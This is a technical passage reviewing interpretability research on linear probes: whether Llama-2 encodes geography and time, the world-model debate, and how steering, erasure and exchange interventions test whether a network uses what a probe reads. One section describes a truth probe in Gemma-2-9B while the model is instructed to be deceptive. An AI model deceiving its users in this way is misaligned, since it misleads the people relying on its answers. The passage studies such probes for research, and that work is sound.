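To see what that processing adds, Barenholtz compared the probes with the country-average predictor described earlier. He calls it an oracle because it is given each place's true country. It has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe. For historical figures, an oracle given only the century of death has an R² that rounds to 1.00.

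Llama-2 orders places within countries only weakly, but its correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude are well above GloVe's 0.06 and 0.05. Within centuries, no representation has a correlation above 0.12 on the full set of figures. Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all differences between predictions within a country. Llama-2's R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Doing the same with centuries raised its R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. Most of the differences between predictions within a group are therefore errors.

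He also removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, and R² fell to 0.01 or less. This drop is weak evidence that the activations encode nothing more than the country, because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. Even if the activations had held the exact latitude of every place, removing country information would have left an R² of at most 0.04.

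A better test is the refitted probe's correlation within countries, which would be 1 for a perfect map. For Llama-2's latitudes it is 0.55, higher than country information alone could produce. Some of this correlation comes from structure that the word vectors share, and removing that structure as well lowers it to 0.46.

The high scores therefore come mostly from sorting places into countries and people into centuries. This sorting isn't trivial, since Llama-2 has to recognise tens of thousands of names, many of them obscure, and its typical error of 758 km is less than a third of the entity vectors' error. We can't tell from the data whether the countries themselves are arranged even roughly as they are on a map.

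### Leaving out continents and periods

One way to find out is to leave out regions too large for their neighbours to fill the gap. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn and computed R² over all the held-out predictions together. It was negative for every representation. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe −0.52 and −0.89. The entity vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. The median errors for Llama-2 vary a great deal between continents:

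| Continent left out | Median latitude error | Median longitude error |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19.5° | 16.9° |
| Americas | 26.6° | 152.5° |
| Asia | 6.5° | 70.3° |
| Europe | 34.4° | 23.6° |
| Oceania | 54.4° | 147.8° |
| None (random split) | 3° | 8° |

Two differences between the tests explain most of the apparent contradiction between this result and the country test, in which Gurnee and Tegmark found predictions clearly better than chance.

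First, leaving out a continent removes all the nearby examples. When France is left out, the probe can still be trained on Belgium, Spain and Switzerland, whose activations resemble those for French places. Without the Americas, almost no training places lie west of about 25 degrees west, so the probe has to extrapolate. The median error of 152 degrees shows that it puts American places far east of their true locations.

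Second, proximity error depends only on which predictions are closer to the true location, while R² depends on squared distances in degrees. Suppose a probe fitted without Oceania puts Sydney in Singapore. This error of 35 degrees of latitude and 47 of longitude greatly lowers R². But Europe, Africa and the Americas contain two-thirds of the places, and nearly all predictions for those places will be even further from Sydney, so the proximity error stays low.

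When whole groups are held out, even guessing the average position of the training places gives a negative R², so a negative score is less bad here than it would usually be. Based on rough values for each continent's average position, that guess would score about −0.3 for latitude and −0.7 for longitude. Llama-2's probe therefore does about as well as a guess that uses no information about the place, and GloVe's does worse.

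Barenholtz tested predictions of year of death by leaving out each of his five periods in turn. Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while GloVe scored −0.11, Word2Vec −0.16 and the entity vectors −0.27. Guessing the training mean would score roughly −0.5, so all five contain some information that generalizes to an unseen period.

Here too, the probe has trouble extrapolating. Llama-2's median error was 509 years for the earliest period and 337 for the latest, but only 97 to 133 for the three in between, close to the 101 years with a random split. This agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a missing century hardly matters. Even so, the probe doesn't date people precisely. The three middle periods each span a little over 200 years, so always guessing the middle of the correct period would typically give an error of only 50 or 60 years.

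### Curved representations of time and space

A probe may fail to extrapolate even when the activations contain a map, because the map might be curved. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the expected shape from a simple property of text. They assume that how often two months, years or places occur together, relative to how common each word is, depends only on the distance between them. For example, March and April would have the same tendency to appear together as September and October.

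The calculation starts from a table with one row and one column for each word. Its entries are approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the individual words. Earlier work had shown that the principal components of word vectors are the leading eigenvectors of such a table. For the twelve months, if only the distance matters, each row of the table is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of a table like this are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves have the largest amplitude, so the first two components go once round the year and draw a circle. For historical years, which don't wrap round, the result is an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

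Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models. The 48 contiguous US states also fitted the theory fairly well, with the leading components varying slowly across the map. The circle of months remained even when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" still indicate which months are close together.

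The theory explains how a linear probe can read a coordinate that isn't stored as a straight line. The probe adds waves together until their sum is nearly a straight line. If places are evenly spaced along a coordinate that runs once round a loop, as longitude does, one sine wave accounts for 61% of the coordinate's variance, three for 83% and ten for 94%. In general, the unexplained share falls roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of principal components the probe can use.

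A sum of waves that is nearly straight between 1150 and 1800 can bend away outside that range, and a longitude probe fitted without the Americas can go wrong there in the same way. A curved map could therefore fail the continent test almost as badly as a list of countries, so the test can't distinguish between them. The theory could also explain why the probe puts a country left out of the fitting in roughly the right direction. France and Spain appear together more often than France and Fiji, so the vectors for France and Spain are more alike. But this resemblance was weak in the two smaller models that Chen and colleagues studied. For each country, they compared its distances to other countries in the activations with the real distances, and the average rank correlation was about 0.2.

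In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) looked for such curves directly in Llama-2-7B. An ordinary ridge probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year, but Modell's method searches for the smooth function of the year that a weighted sum of the activations can predict best, then for the next best function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Modell fitted it to 29,503 songs, films and books and to 17,381 places in the mainland United States, all from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets.

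For release dates, the best-predicted function was very nearly the year itself, so the ordinary probe was already using the right target. For US places, the best-predicted function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude. Other functions of place were also predictable, so the activations contain more information about location than two coordinates. After a rotation that makes each function close to zero for most items, the first five time functions separated the decades, and many of the first 32 space functions picked out individual states.

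This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's guess that the model represents a location as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales, from continents to neighbourhoods. But the rotation favours functions concentrated in one area, so some state-sized patches would probably appear in any smooth map. The evidence that the model represents states themselves depends on how closely the patches follow state borders.

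### Pain and emotion

Word associations can also explain much of what probes find in more abstract subjects. Barenholtz used averaged word vectors to test two recent claims about language models, with classifiers instead of ridge regression.

Tagliabue and colleagues reported a "pain direction" in 25 models that separates descriptions of painful situations from matched controls. On the main set of sentences, the models scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged word vectors scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on the same set, but did much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, scoring 0.66 to 0.71. The pain direction separated the two in every language model.

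The other claim concerned emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew and colleagues had used stories written without the name of the emotion or its synonyms, so that the directions they found would reflect the concept rather than the word. Their stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used a replication set with twelve emotions. Averaged word vectors assigned 41 to 51% of the stories to the right emotion, against 8% for guessing. A story that avoids the word "desperate" can still mention arrest, unemployment and a broken marriage, which are also associated with desperation.

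Both original studies also changed the activations and observed effects on the text the models generated. Word vectors don't generate text, so the word-vector baseline weakens only the evidence from decoding.

### Whether this is a world model

The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the phrase "world model" when the Llama-2 results came out in 2023. He largely accepted the results, but he pointed out that other researchers had extracted rough geography from text in 2009 and 2017 with much simpler methods. He also argued that a correlation with location is not the same as a map. Gurnee and Tegmark's plot of the world places dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean.

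The cities that the probe places in the Atlantic are weaker evidence for Marcus's view than they seem. Suppose the activation for "Cambridge" doesn't distinguish the city in England from the one in Massachusetts. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is then halfway between them, in the sea. This error occurs because the probe has to give a single point, so it doesn't show that the model represents Cambridge as being there. It still supports Marcus in another way, because it means a probe's output can't be taken as a position that the model itself uses.

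Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus quotes, proposed testing whether the model uses the decoded positions by asking it for the distance between a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic and one that the probe places correctly. If the model calculates with the decoded positions, its answer should be wrong by a corresponding amount. Davis was very confident that it would not be. He also complained that the decoded longitude runs from −180 to 180 without the two ends meeting, but the globe probe shows that this comes from the choice of target.

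Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a world model. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) suggest that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, maps its activations to a simplified description of the world. They call the model "learned" only if no equally simple function can recover the same description from the network's input. Otherwise, the probe may only be finding something that was already in the data. They discuss Gurnee and Tegmark's geography results because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of places that a linear function can recover.

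Whether Llama-2 learned its map of places depends on what we count as its input. If the input is only the few tokens of a name given to the model during probing, then the map is learned, because no linear function of those tokens will locate a town whose name is new to the probe. If the input is the whole training text, much of the map was already there, and word vectors show how much. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding can't settle whether language models have world models.

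To address the objection that probe results show only correlation, Chen and colleagues adjusted the activations for a city so that the location decoded by their probe moved closer to the true one. This improved both the model's next-word predictions and the accuracy of a classifier that identifies the city's country from the last layer. Moving the decoded location further away made both worse.

The intervention shows that the probe's directions affect the output, but not that they form a map. Moving the activations towards the true location also moves them towards the true country. If the network stored only countries, the probe's weights would point along the country directions, and the intervention would supply the right answer.

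A more telling test is to push the model towards a false value and see whether its answers shift to match. Modell did this for release dates by adding the vector for a chosen year to the activation at the end of a title. In the earlier layers, this made Llama-2-7B more likely to give a date within two years of the chosen one, although the effect varied with the year and the layer.

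## Whether the network uses what the probe reads

When Modell pushed Llama-2-7B's activations towards a chosen year, the release dates the model gave also shifted. A high R² does not guarantee this effect, because later layers process an activation through their own weights, which may not resemble the probe's.

### Information that later layers ignore

Suppose a unit in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, r₁h₁ + … + r_dh_d. Ignoring rescaling, adding a vector v to the activation changes this sum by r·v = r₁v₁ + … + r_dv_d. If r·v is zero for every later unit, a probe can still read the information along v, but the network carries it to the end without using it.

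Position can have the same effect. After the last attention step, the prediction at the end of a sentence depends only on the activation at that position. A probe might read latitude perfectly from the last-layer activation of a place name earlier in the sentence, but that activation can no longer influence the prediction at the end.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a related case in which linear probes could read from a language model's activations which of two things causes the other, but the model's Yes or No answers did not reflect this.

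Probe scores can also be too uniform across layers to locate the layer where an edit works. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the whole activation scored near its maximum at every layer. A probe limited to one direction was informative from layer 0 to 15, but edits along that direction had their largest effect at layer 5. In BAGEL, probes succeeded only at some layers, and edits along one direction had no effect.

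### Probe weights and signal patterns

Even when the network does use the target, the probe's weights may point in the wrong direction for an intervention. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with two measurement channels. The first contains a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as a heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance:

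x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The best linear predictor of s is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). The second channel contains no signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the disturbance.

A classifier can even give the larger weight to a channel that is almost uncorrelated with the condition it has to identify. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the second has one of 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first and reaches a correlation of 0.92. A surgeon who used such weights to decide which brain tissue controls a function could cut in the wrong place.

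Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal, from a pattern, which describes how the activations change when the signal changes. For a single target, the pattern is

a = Σw / variance of the predictions,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If s has variance 1 and d has variance 9, multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only. For an OLS probe, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each activation entry with the target.

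A ridge penalty moves the weights towards this pattern. In the example, the weights are proportional to (9 + λ/n, −9), so the second shrinks relative to the first as λ grows. At λ/n = 9 the second is half the size of the first, and as λ goes to infinity the direction approaches (1, 0). Prediction gets worse because the probe no longer cancels the disturbance, with R² falling from 1 to 0.12 at λ/n = 9.

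The difference matters when someone adds a probe's weights to an activation. Adding (1, −1) raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, the same change as if s rose by 2 and d fell by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged.

Standardising the activations can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a probe gives equal weights to two standardised entries whose original standard deviations are 0.1 and 10. To read the original activations, the researcher divides each weight by its entry's standard deviation, which gives weights in the ratio 10 to 0.1. To move both entries by the same number of standard deviations, she has to multiply instead, which gives 0.1 to 10. *RAPTOR* divides, so it steers with the weights used to read the original activations.

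### Erasing a direction

In an erasure test, the researcher removes the activation's component along a direction v of length one and checks whether the output gets worse:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Here h has its mean subtracted, so the edit replaces the component with its average. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Elazar and colleagues introduced this use of probe directions, which became known as amnesic probing. They removed the directions a probe had found and measured how much performance changed. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

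If the output doesn't change, the network may still use the target, because erasing one direction often leaves a copy elsewhere. In the two-channel example, erasing (1, −1) leaves s/2 + d in both channels, from which a new probe could predict s with an R² of 0.03. If the disturbance had variance 1 instead of 9, R² would be 0.20. Erasing the pattern (1, 0) instead leaves only the disturbance. In general, after the direction of the covariance between activations and target is erased, no linear probe on the remaining activations can predict the target better than its mean does, at least with unlimited data, though a nonlinear copy could survive.

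Erasure can also damage the output by removing information other than the property being tested. A direction that predicts latitude probably also carries information about language and climate, so removing it could make the model worse at describing a town even if the model never uses latitude. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that requires an erasure to be complete and selective, meaning it removes all of the property and little else.

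### Steering along a direction

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation:

h′ = h + αv.

If v encodes the year and the network uses it, a positive α should shift the model's answers toward later years. But adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the output, so the researcher should compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. She should also compare α with the natural spread of the activations along v. If that spread is 2 and α is 50, the test shows how the network responds to an activation it would never compute by itself.

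A push that is too small causes the opposite error. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) fitted yes/no probes to six sizes of the language model Pythia at eight points in training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes separated the two classes almost perfectly at every size. Xun added a vector of length one along the probe's weights and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, the effect was no larger than random directions typically produced.

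Xun concludes that probes can read information long before it affects the model's behaviour. The steering result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A vector of length one can be very small compared with a residual-stream activation, although Xun reports that stronger steering within the tested range also had no effect. The steering vectors were probe weights, which can be a poor choice for the reason Haufe and colleagues give. Early in training, the largest models' answers were close to chance, so there was little behaviour to steer.

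### Exchanging a value between two inputs

An exchange test takes two inputs, a base and a source, and gives the base activation the source's value along v:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

If v carries the birth year that the model uses, the model should now give the source person's birth decade for someone born in the 1920s. This test is more specific than steering because the source determines the expected answer. The edit also has a natural size, since the new value along v comes from a real activation.

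The edited activation as a whole can still be unnatural. Suppose one entry records the year but no later layer uses it, and a second entry can affect the output but is always 0 in practice. The first entry is −1 for the base and +1 for the source. If v points equally along both entries, replacing the base's value along v with the source's adds 1 to each. The second entry is now 1, which never happens naturally, and the output changes. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses the year along v.

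*Pretty Linear Liars* cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), who warn that unnatural values can activate pathways a network doesn't otherwise use. It argues that copying a value from a real source limits this risk, but in the example every value copied along v is real. Ridge regression protects better here because it gives no weight to an entry that never varies.

### Why OLS puts its weight on quiet directions

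*Pretty Linear Liars*, a workshop paper from November 2026 by Emneby, Yocum and Allen, tests directly whether a ridge penalty helps to find directions that work in interventions. It starts from the weight a probe gives to one principal direction. In the earlier formula for that weight, sᵢ(uᵢᵀy) / (sᵢ² + λ), the numerator is n times the covariance between the target and the items' positions along the direction, and sᵢ² is n times the variance of those positions. Dividing top and bottom by n gives

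w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n).

This form makes clear what happens along a direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a sample, the covariance won't be exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_vσ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the activations along the direction and of the target. An OLS probe divides this by σ_v², which gives a typical weight of

σ_f / (σ_v√n).

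The less the activations vary along an irrelevant direction, the larger its OLS weight.

Suppose there are 8,000 items and the target has variance 1. Along one direction, the activations have a standard deviation of 2 and a real correlation of 0.3 with the target, so the OLS weight is 0.6/4 = 0.15. Along another, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the correlation is pure noise, but the typical OLS weight is 1.12, more than seven times as large. With a ridge penalty of λ = 10,000, λ/n is 1.25, and the weights shrink to 0.114 and 0.00009.

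The noisy direction has little effect on the OLS probe's predictions. Its weight is 1.12 and its standard deviation is 0.01, so it contributes only 0.011, compared with 0.30 from the real signal. But it still dominates the direction of the weight vector, so an OLS probe can predict reasonably well while pointing almost entirely along directions unrelated to the target.

As λ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to the activations' covariances with the target, as in Haufe and colleagues' pattern for OLS. A strong penalty therefore doesn't simply favour the directions with the most variance, because a high-variance direction unrelated to the target has a covariance near zero and gets almost no weight relative to the others.

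### The small transformer

Emneby and colleagues first needed a network for which they could calculate the correct output after any edit. They used a four-layer transformer from earlier work, trained on sequences from a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, an observer has to track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are the target, and they determine the correct prediction exactly.

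The researchers recorded the network's 64-number activation for each of the 9,840 possible sequences of one to eight symbols, and weighted each sequence by its probability. They then made the smallest change to the activation that would move the probe's reading to a chosen set of probabilities, and compared the network's next prediction with the correct one.

As a reference for what an effective direction looks like, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains directions on the results of exchanges instead of on decoding. The table includes their second test, on birth years in Llama-2-7B. All errors are mean squared errors, and the ridge probe shown is the one that did best in the interventions.

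| Network and method | Decoding error, all data | Decoding error, held out | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, OLS | 0.000095 | 0.00043 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.0049 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | not reported | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, OLS | 0.067 | 0.38 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
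| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | not reported | 6.4 | 0° |

On the small transformer, the OLS probe decodes better than the ridge probe even on held-out sequences, where its error is about eleven times smaller, so cross-validation would select it over the ridge probe. But steering with the OLS probe has almost no effect, and its intervention error is about 110 times that of the ridge probe.

The OLS probe fails because its weights are very large. The change in activations needed to move a probe's reading by a given amount is inversely proportional to the length of its weight vector, so a tiny edit produces the desired reading but barely affects the rest of the network.

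The low held-out error is not very surprising, because the data contain every short sequence, so most held-out sequences differ from some training sequence only in an early symbol. A small covariance along a direction in which the activations vary little can then appear in both the training and held-out data, even though the network never uses that direction.

One direction holds 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight and has a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. That variance is probably rounding error, and many regression routines would discard the direction. But the problem extends beyond this direction. The seven directions with the largest OLS weights hold over 99.9% of the squared weight, and when the researchers restricted DAS to those seven, it found no direction that changed the output.

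### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The second test used 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The researchers gave the model each name followed by "was born in 19" and averaged the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the model's probability for each as the next digit, to get an expected decade. They fitted probes for the true birth year at the last token of the name in layer 8, where interventions worked best. They then swapped values between people along each probe's direction and compared the new expected decade with the decade of the person whose value was swapped in.

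The birth years have variance 1 after standardising, so R² is approximately one minus the decoding error. On the training data, R² is 0.93 for OLS and 0.75 for ridge. On held-out people, it is 0.62 for OLS and 0.72 for ridge. Here the held-out score correctly favours the ridge probe, but a reader could not tell from an R² of 0.62 that the OLS direction is useless for intervention. Its intervention error is 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

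Much of the difference arises because the activations naturally vary less along the OLS direction (variance 0.021) than along the ridge direction (3.83), so a typical exchange moves the activation more than 13 times as far along the ridge direction. The researchers also found evidence that the OLS probe had not combined many low-variance directions into a useful one. When they restricted DAS to the 100 principal directions with the largest OLS weights, it again found nothing that changed the output. However, those directions hold only 35% of the OLS probe's squared weight, so the search was not exhaustive.

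The ridge probe gives little weight to the largest source of variation, the first principal direction, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction. To find which principal directions covary with birth year, the researchers computed the directions on half of the people and measured each one's covariance with birth year on the other half. The covariance was more than three standard errors from zero for 120 of the 4,096 directions, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

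The most interesting result is that the ridge probe's direction came within 26 degrees of the DAS direction, which was trained entirely on interventions. The probe was fitted only to birth years, with interventions used just to choose λ. By comparison, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within about three degrees of perpendicular.

The reduction in intervention error from 13.7 to 7.1 is harder to interpret, because an edit that destroyed the information about birth year could have a similar effect. If such an edit made the model always give the average decade, the error would also roughly halve, provided that the unedited answers vary about as much as the true decades and that base and source are unrelated. The paper's plot of actual against expected shifts doesn't rule this out, because moving every answer to the average also produces a positive slope. A more convincing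 test would keep the base person fixed, vary the source and check that the answer follows the source. There is some reason to expect that it would, since Heinzerling and Inui, whose data the paper uses, had already found directions that shift numerical answers.

### Choosing λ by intervention

In both networks, the decoding error on the fitting data necessarily rises with λ, while the intervention error first falls and then rises. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend fitting probes over a range of penalties and keeping the one with the lowest intervention error. Choosing λ by held-out R², as is usual, selects for decoding accuracy and may give a direction that is less useful for intervention.

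It is unclear how much this matters in a language model. For Llama-2-7B, the paper compares the best ridge probe for interventions with OLS, not with the ridge probe that cross-validation would have chosen. The two ridge penalties could be close, because the OLS probe overfits badly there and cross-validation would also choose a large λ. In the small transformer they differ greatly, but its data are exhaustive and almost free of noise.

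The method also needs a test with a known right answer. Birth years allow such a test, because the source's decade specifies what the edited model should output. For a quantity such as text difficulty, it is less clear what the model should do after an edit.

A researcher who chooses λ this way should use one set of base and source pairs to choose it and another to report the result. Emneby and colleagues used the same data for both. They chose among only about a dozen penalties, so the bias is probably small, but they also chose the layer by its intervention effect.

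The paper covers one language model and one kind of target. Its theory explains why OLS fails but does not guarantee that ridge finds the direction a network uses. If the network reads the target along a low-variance direction, a strong penalty suppresses that direction along with the noise. Even the best ridge probe gave only partial control over the answers.

### Stable directions

A direction that changes whenever the researcher collects new data is unlikely to be what the network uses. *RAPTOR* measures how stable the direction is for yes/no probes, which it fits using logistic regression with a ridge penalty, choosing λ by accuracy on validation data. It drops a random fifth of the labelled examples, refits the probe, repeats this 20 times and averages the cosine between the resulting directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

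Over 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median was 0.90 for *RAPTOR* and 0.81 for the same probe with a fixed, untuned penalty. Tuning the penalty gave a more stable direction in 15 of the 18. Both medians are higher than they would be for separate samples, because any two of the reduced datasets share most of their examples.

Directions based on averaging, such as the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, were even more stable. This fits the formula for the weights, since the difference in means is proportional to the covariance between the activations and a yes/no target, and the direction of the ridge weights approaches it as λ grows. But here too, greater stability came with lower accuracy. The difference in means was less accurate by about 7 percentage points on average across layers.

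*RAPTOR* also includes a theoretical model in which the learned direction consists of a part along the ideal direction, of size α, and a perpendicular part caused by noise, of size σ. For probes fitted to independent samples, the expected cosine is roughly

α² / (α² + σ²).

A penalty that reduces σ more than α makes the probe more stable. In this model, however, the ideal direction is the one that generates the labels, which may not be the one the network reads. The OLS probe on the small transformer has no effect, even though it would be perfectly reproducible because its data include every sequence.

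*RAPTOR* reports a 100% success rate for steering, where success means pushing each activation until the probe itself gives a probability of at least 0.9999 or at most 0.0001. A large enough push along the probe's weights will always do this, so the test succeeds by construction. The median push in each experiment was between 3.6 and 12.4, but the largest was 249, which may be far outside the natural range. The paper acknowledges that reaching the probe's target does not guarantee good text. In a separate test, a language model acted as a blinded judge of text generated from 100 neutral film prompts, each run three times with different random seeds. Steering changed the sentiment of the text more strongly than a competing method did.

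### Taking a truthfulness probe apart

A direction can affect the output overall even if the parts with the largest probe weights contribute little. Tiwari and colleagues examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by instructing the model to be deceptive and asking it whether statements were true or false. At layer 20, the direction of their truth probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly.

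They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of 16,384. For each feature, they measured how closely its direction aligned with the probe and how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features ranked in the top 100 on both measures, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

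The researchers then removed equal numbers of features from the activations and counted how often the answer flipped between True and False. The model gave valid answers throughout.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features with the largest contributions to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| 16 features on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
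| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The probe direction therefore affects the answers, but alignment with it is a poor guide to which features matter because it ignores how strongly a feature is active. A feature can point in the same direction as the probe and still contribute little if its activation is almost always near zero, just as a large OLS weight has little effect along a direction in which activations barely vary. Taking activity into account nearly tripled the number of flips.

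Tiwari and colleagues also found that removing the features on both lists changed the answer from True to False for 86 statements and from False to True for only 4. They regard this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. But part of the imbalance arose because the model had answered True to 710 of the 800 statements, which left far more True answers to flip. Removing the features flipped 12% of the True answers and 4% of the False ones. It also didn't make the model more honest, as accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

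The paper's appendix compares the 30 features with the largest weights in logistic probes fitted with and without a ridge penalty. Features shared with the unpenalised probe made up 62% of all the features on either list with a weak penalty, 43% with a penalty ten times stronger and 7% with one a hundred times stronger. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. A claim about which features the probe relies on therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the penalty, and accuracy gives hardly any reason to prefer one penalty to another. The study covers one model and one layer, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

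### When weak decodability hides a causal role

Researchers often treat decoding as a necessary first step. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, states that decodability is necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. Calling it necessary is reasonable if any function of the activation counts as a decoder, but not if only a linear probe does.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between decodability and causal influence in a vision transformer they trained to count between one and ten black shapes. The transformer divides an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and predicts the count from an extra token, CLS, that collects information from the patches. They fitted linear classifiers for the count at each layer and tested causal influence by copying a token's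 whole activation from one image to another.

In the middle layers, probes could read the count only weakly from patches that contained an object. But copying such a patch from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the prediction from 1 to 2, even when the second image already contained the same object. In the final layers, probes read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the patches no longer changed the prediction because CLS had already collected the information used for it. Probes read the count from CLS with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying CLS affected the prediction only in the final layers, probably because attention was still adding information to it before then.

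Huang and Chang suggest that object patches in the middle layers hold only a rough trace of the total. Results from images with more objects support this, since copying one patch from an image with three objects into an image with one raised the prediction to 2 but never to 3. The exact count may therefore have been the wrong target for the probes. Copying a whole activation also transfers everything it contains, while a linear probe reads only one kind of information from it.

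The probes may also have had too little data. A quarter of the 1,000 images were reserved for testing, so each probe had 750 training examples for 768 activation entries. The paper mentions no penalty, and without one, OLS probes do worst when these two numbers are nearly equal. Some of the information that seemed weak in the middle layers might have been readable with a suitable λ. Huang and Chang report the same pattern for 20 pairs of images, but all of them come from one network.

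The birth-year experiment is a milder example. Of the three directions tested, the DAS direction has the strongest effect on Llama-2-7B's answers, but a linear readout along it has an R² of only 0.31, even on the data used to fit it. A search for the best decoder would have chosen the OLS probe, which reaches 0.93 on the same data but has no effect on the model's answers.
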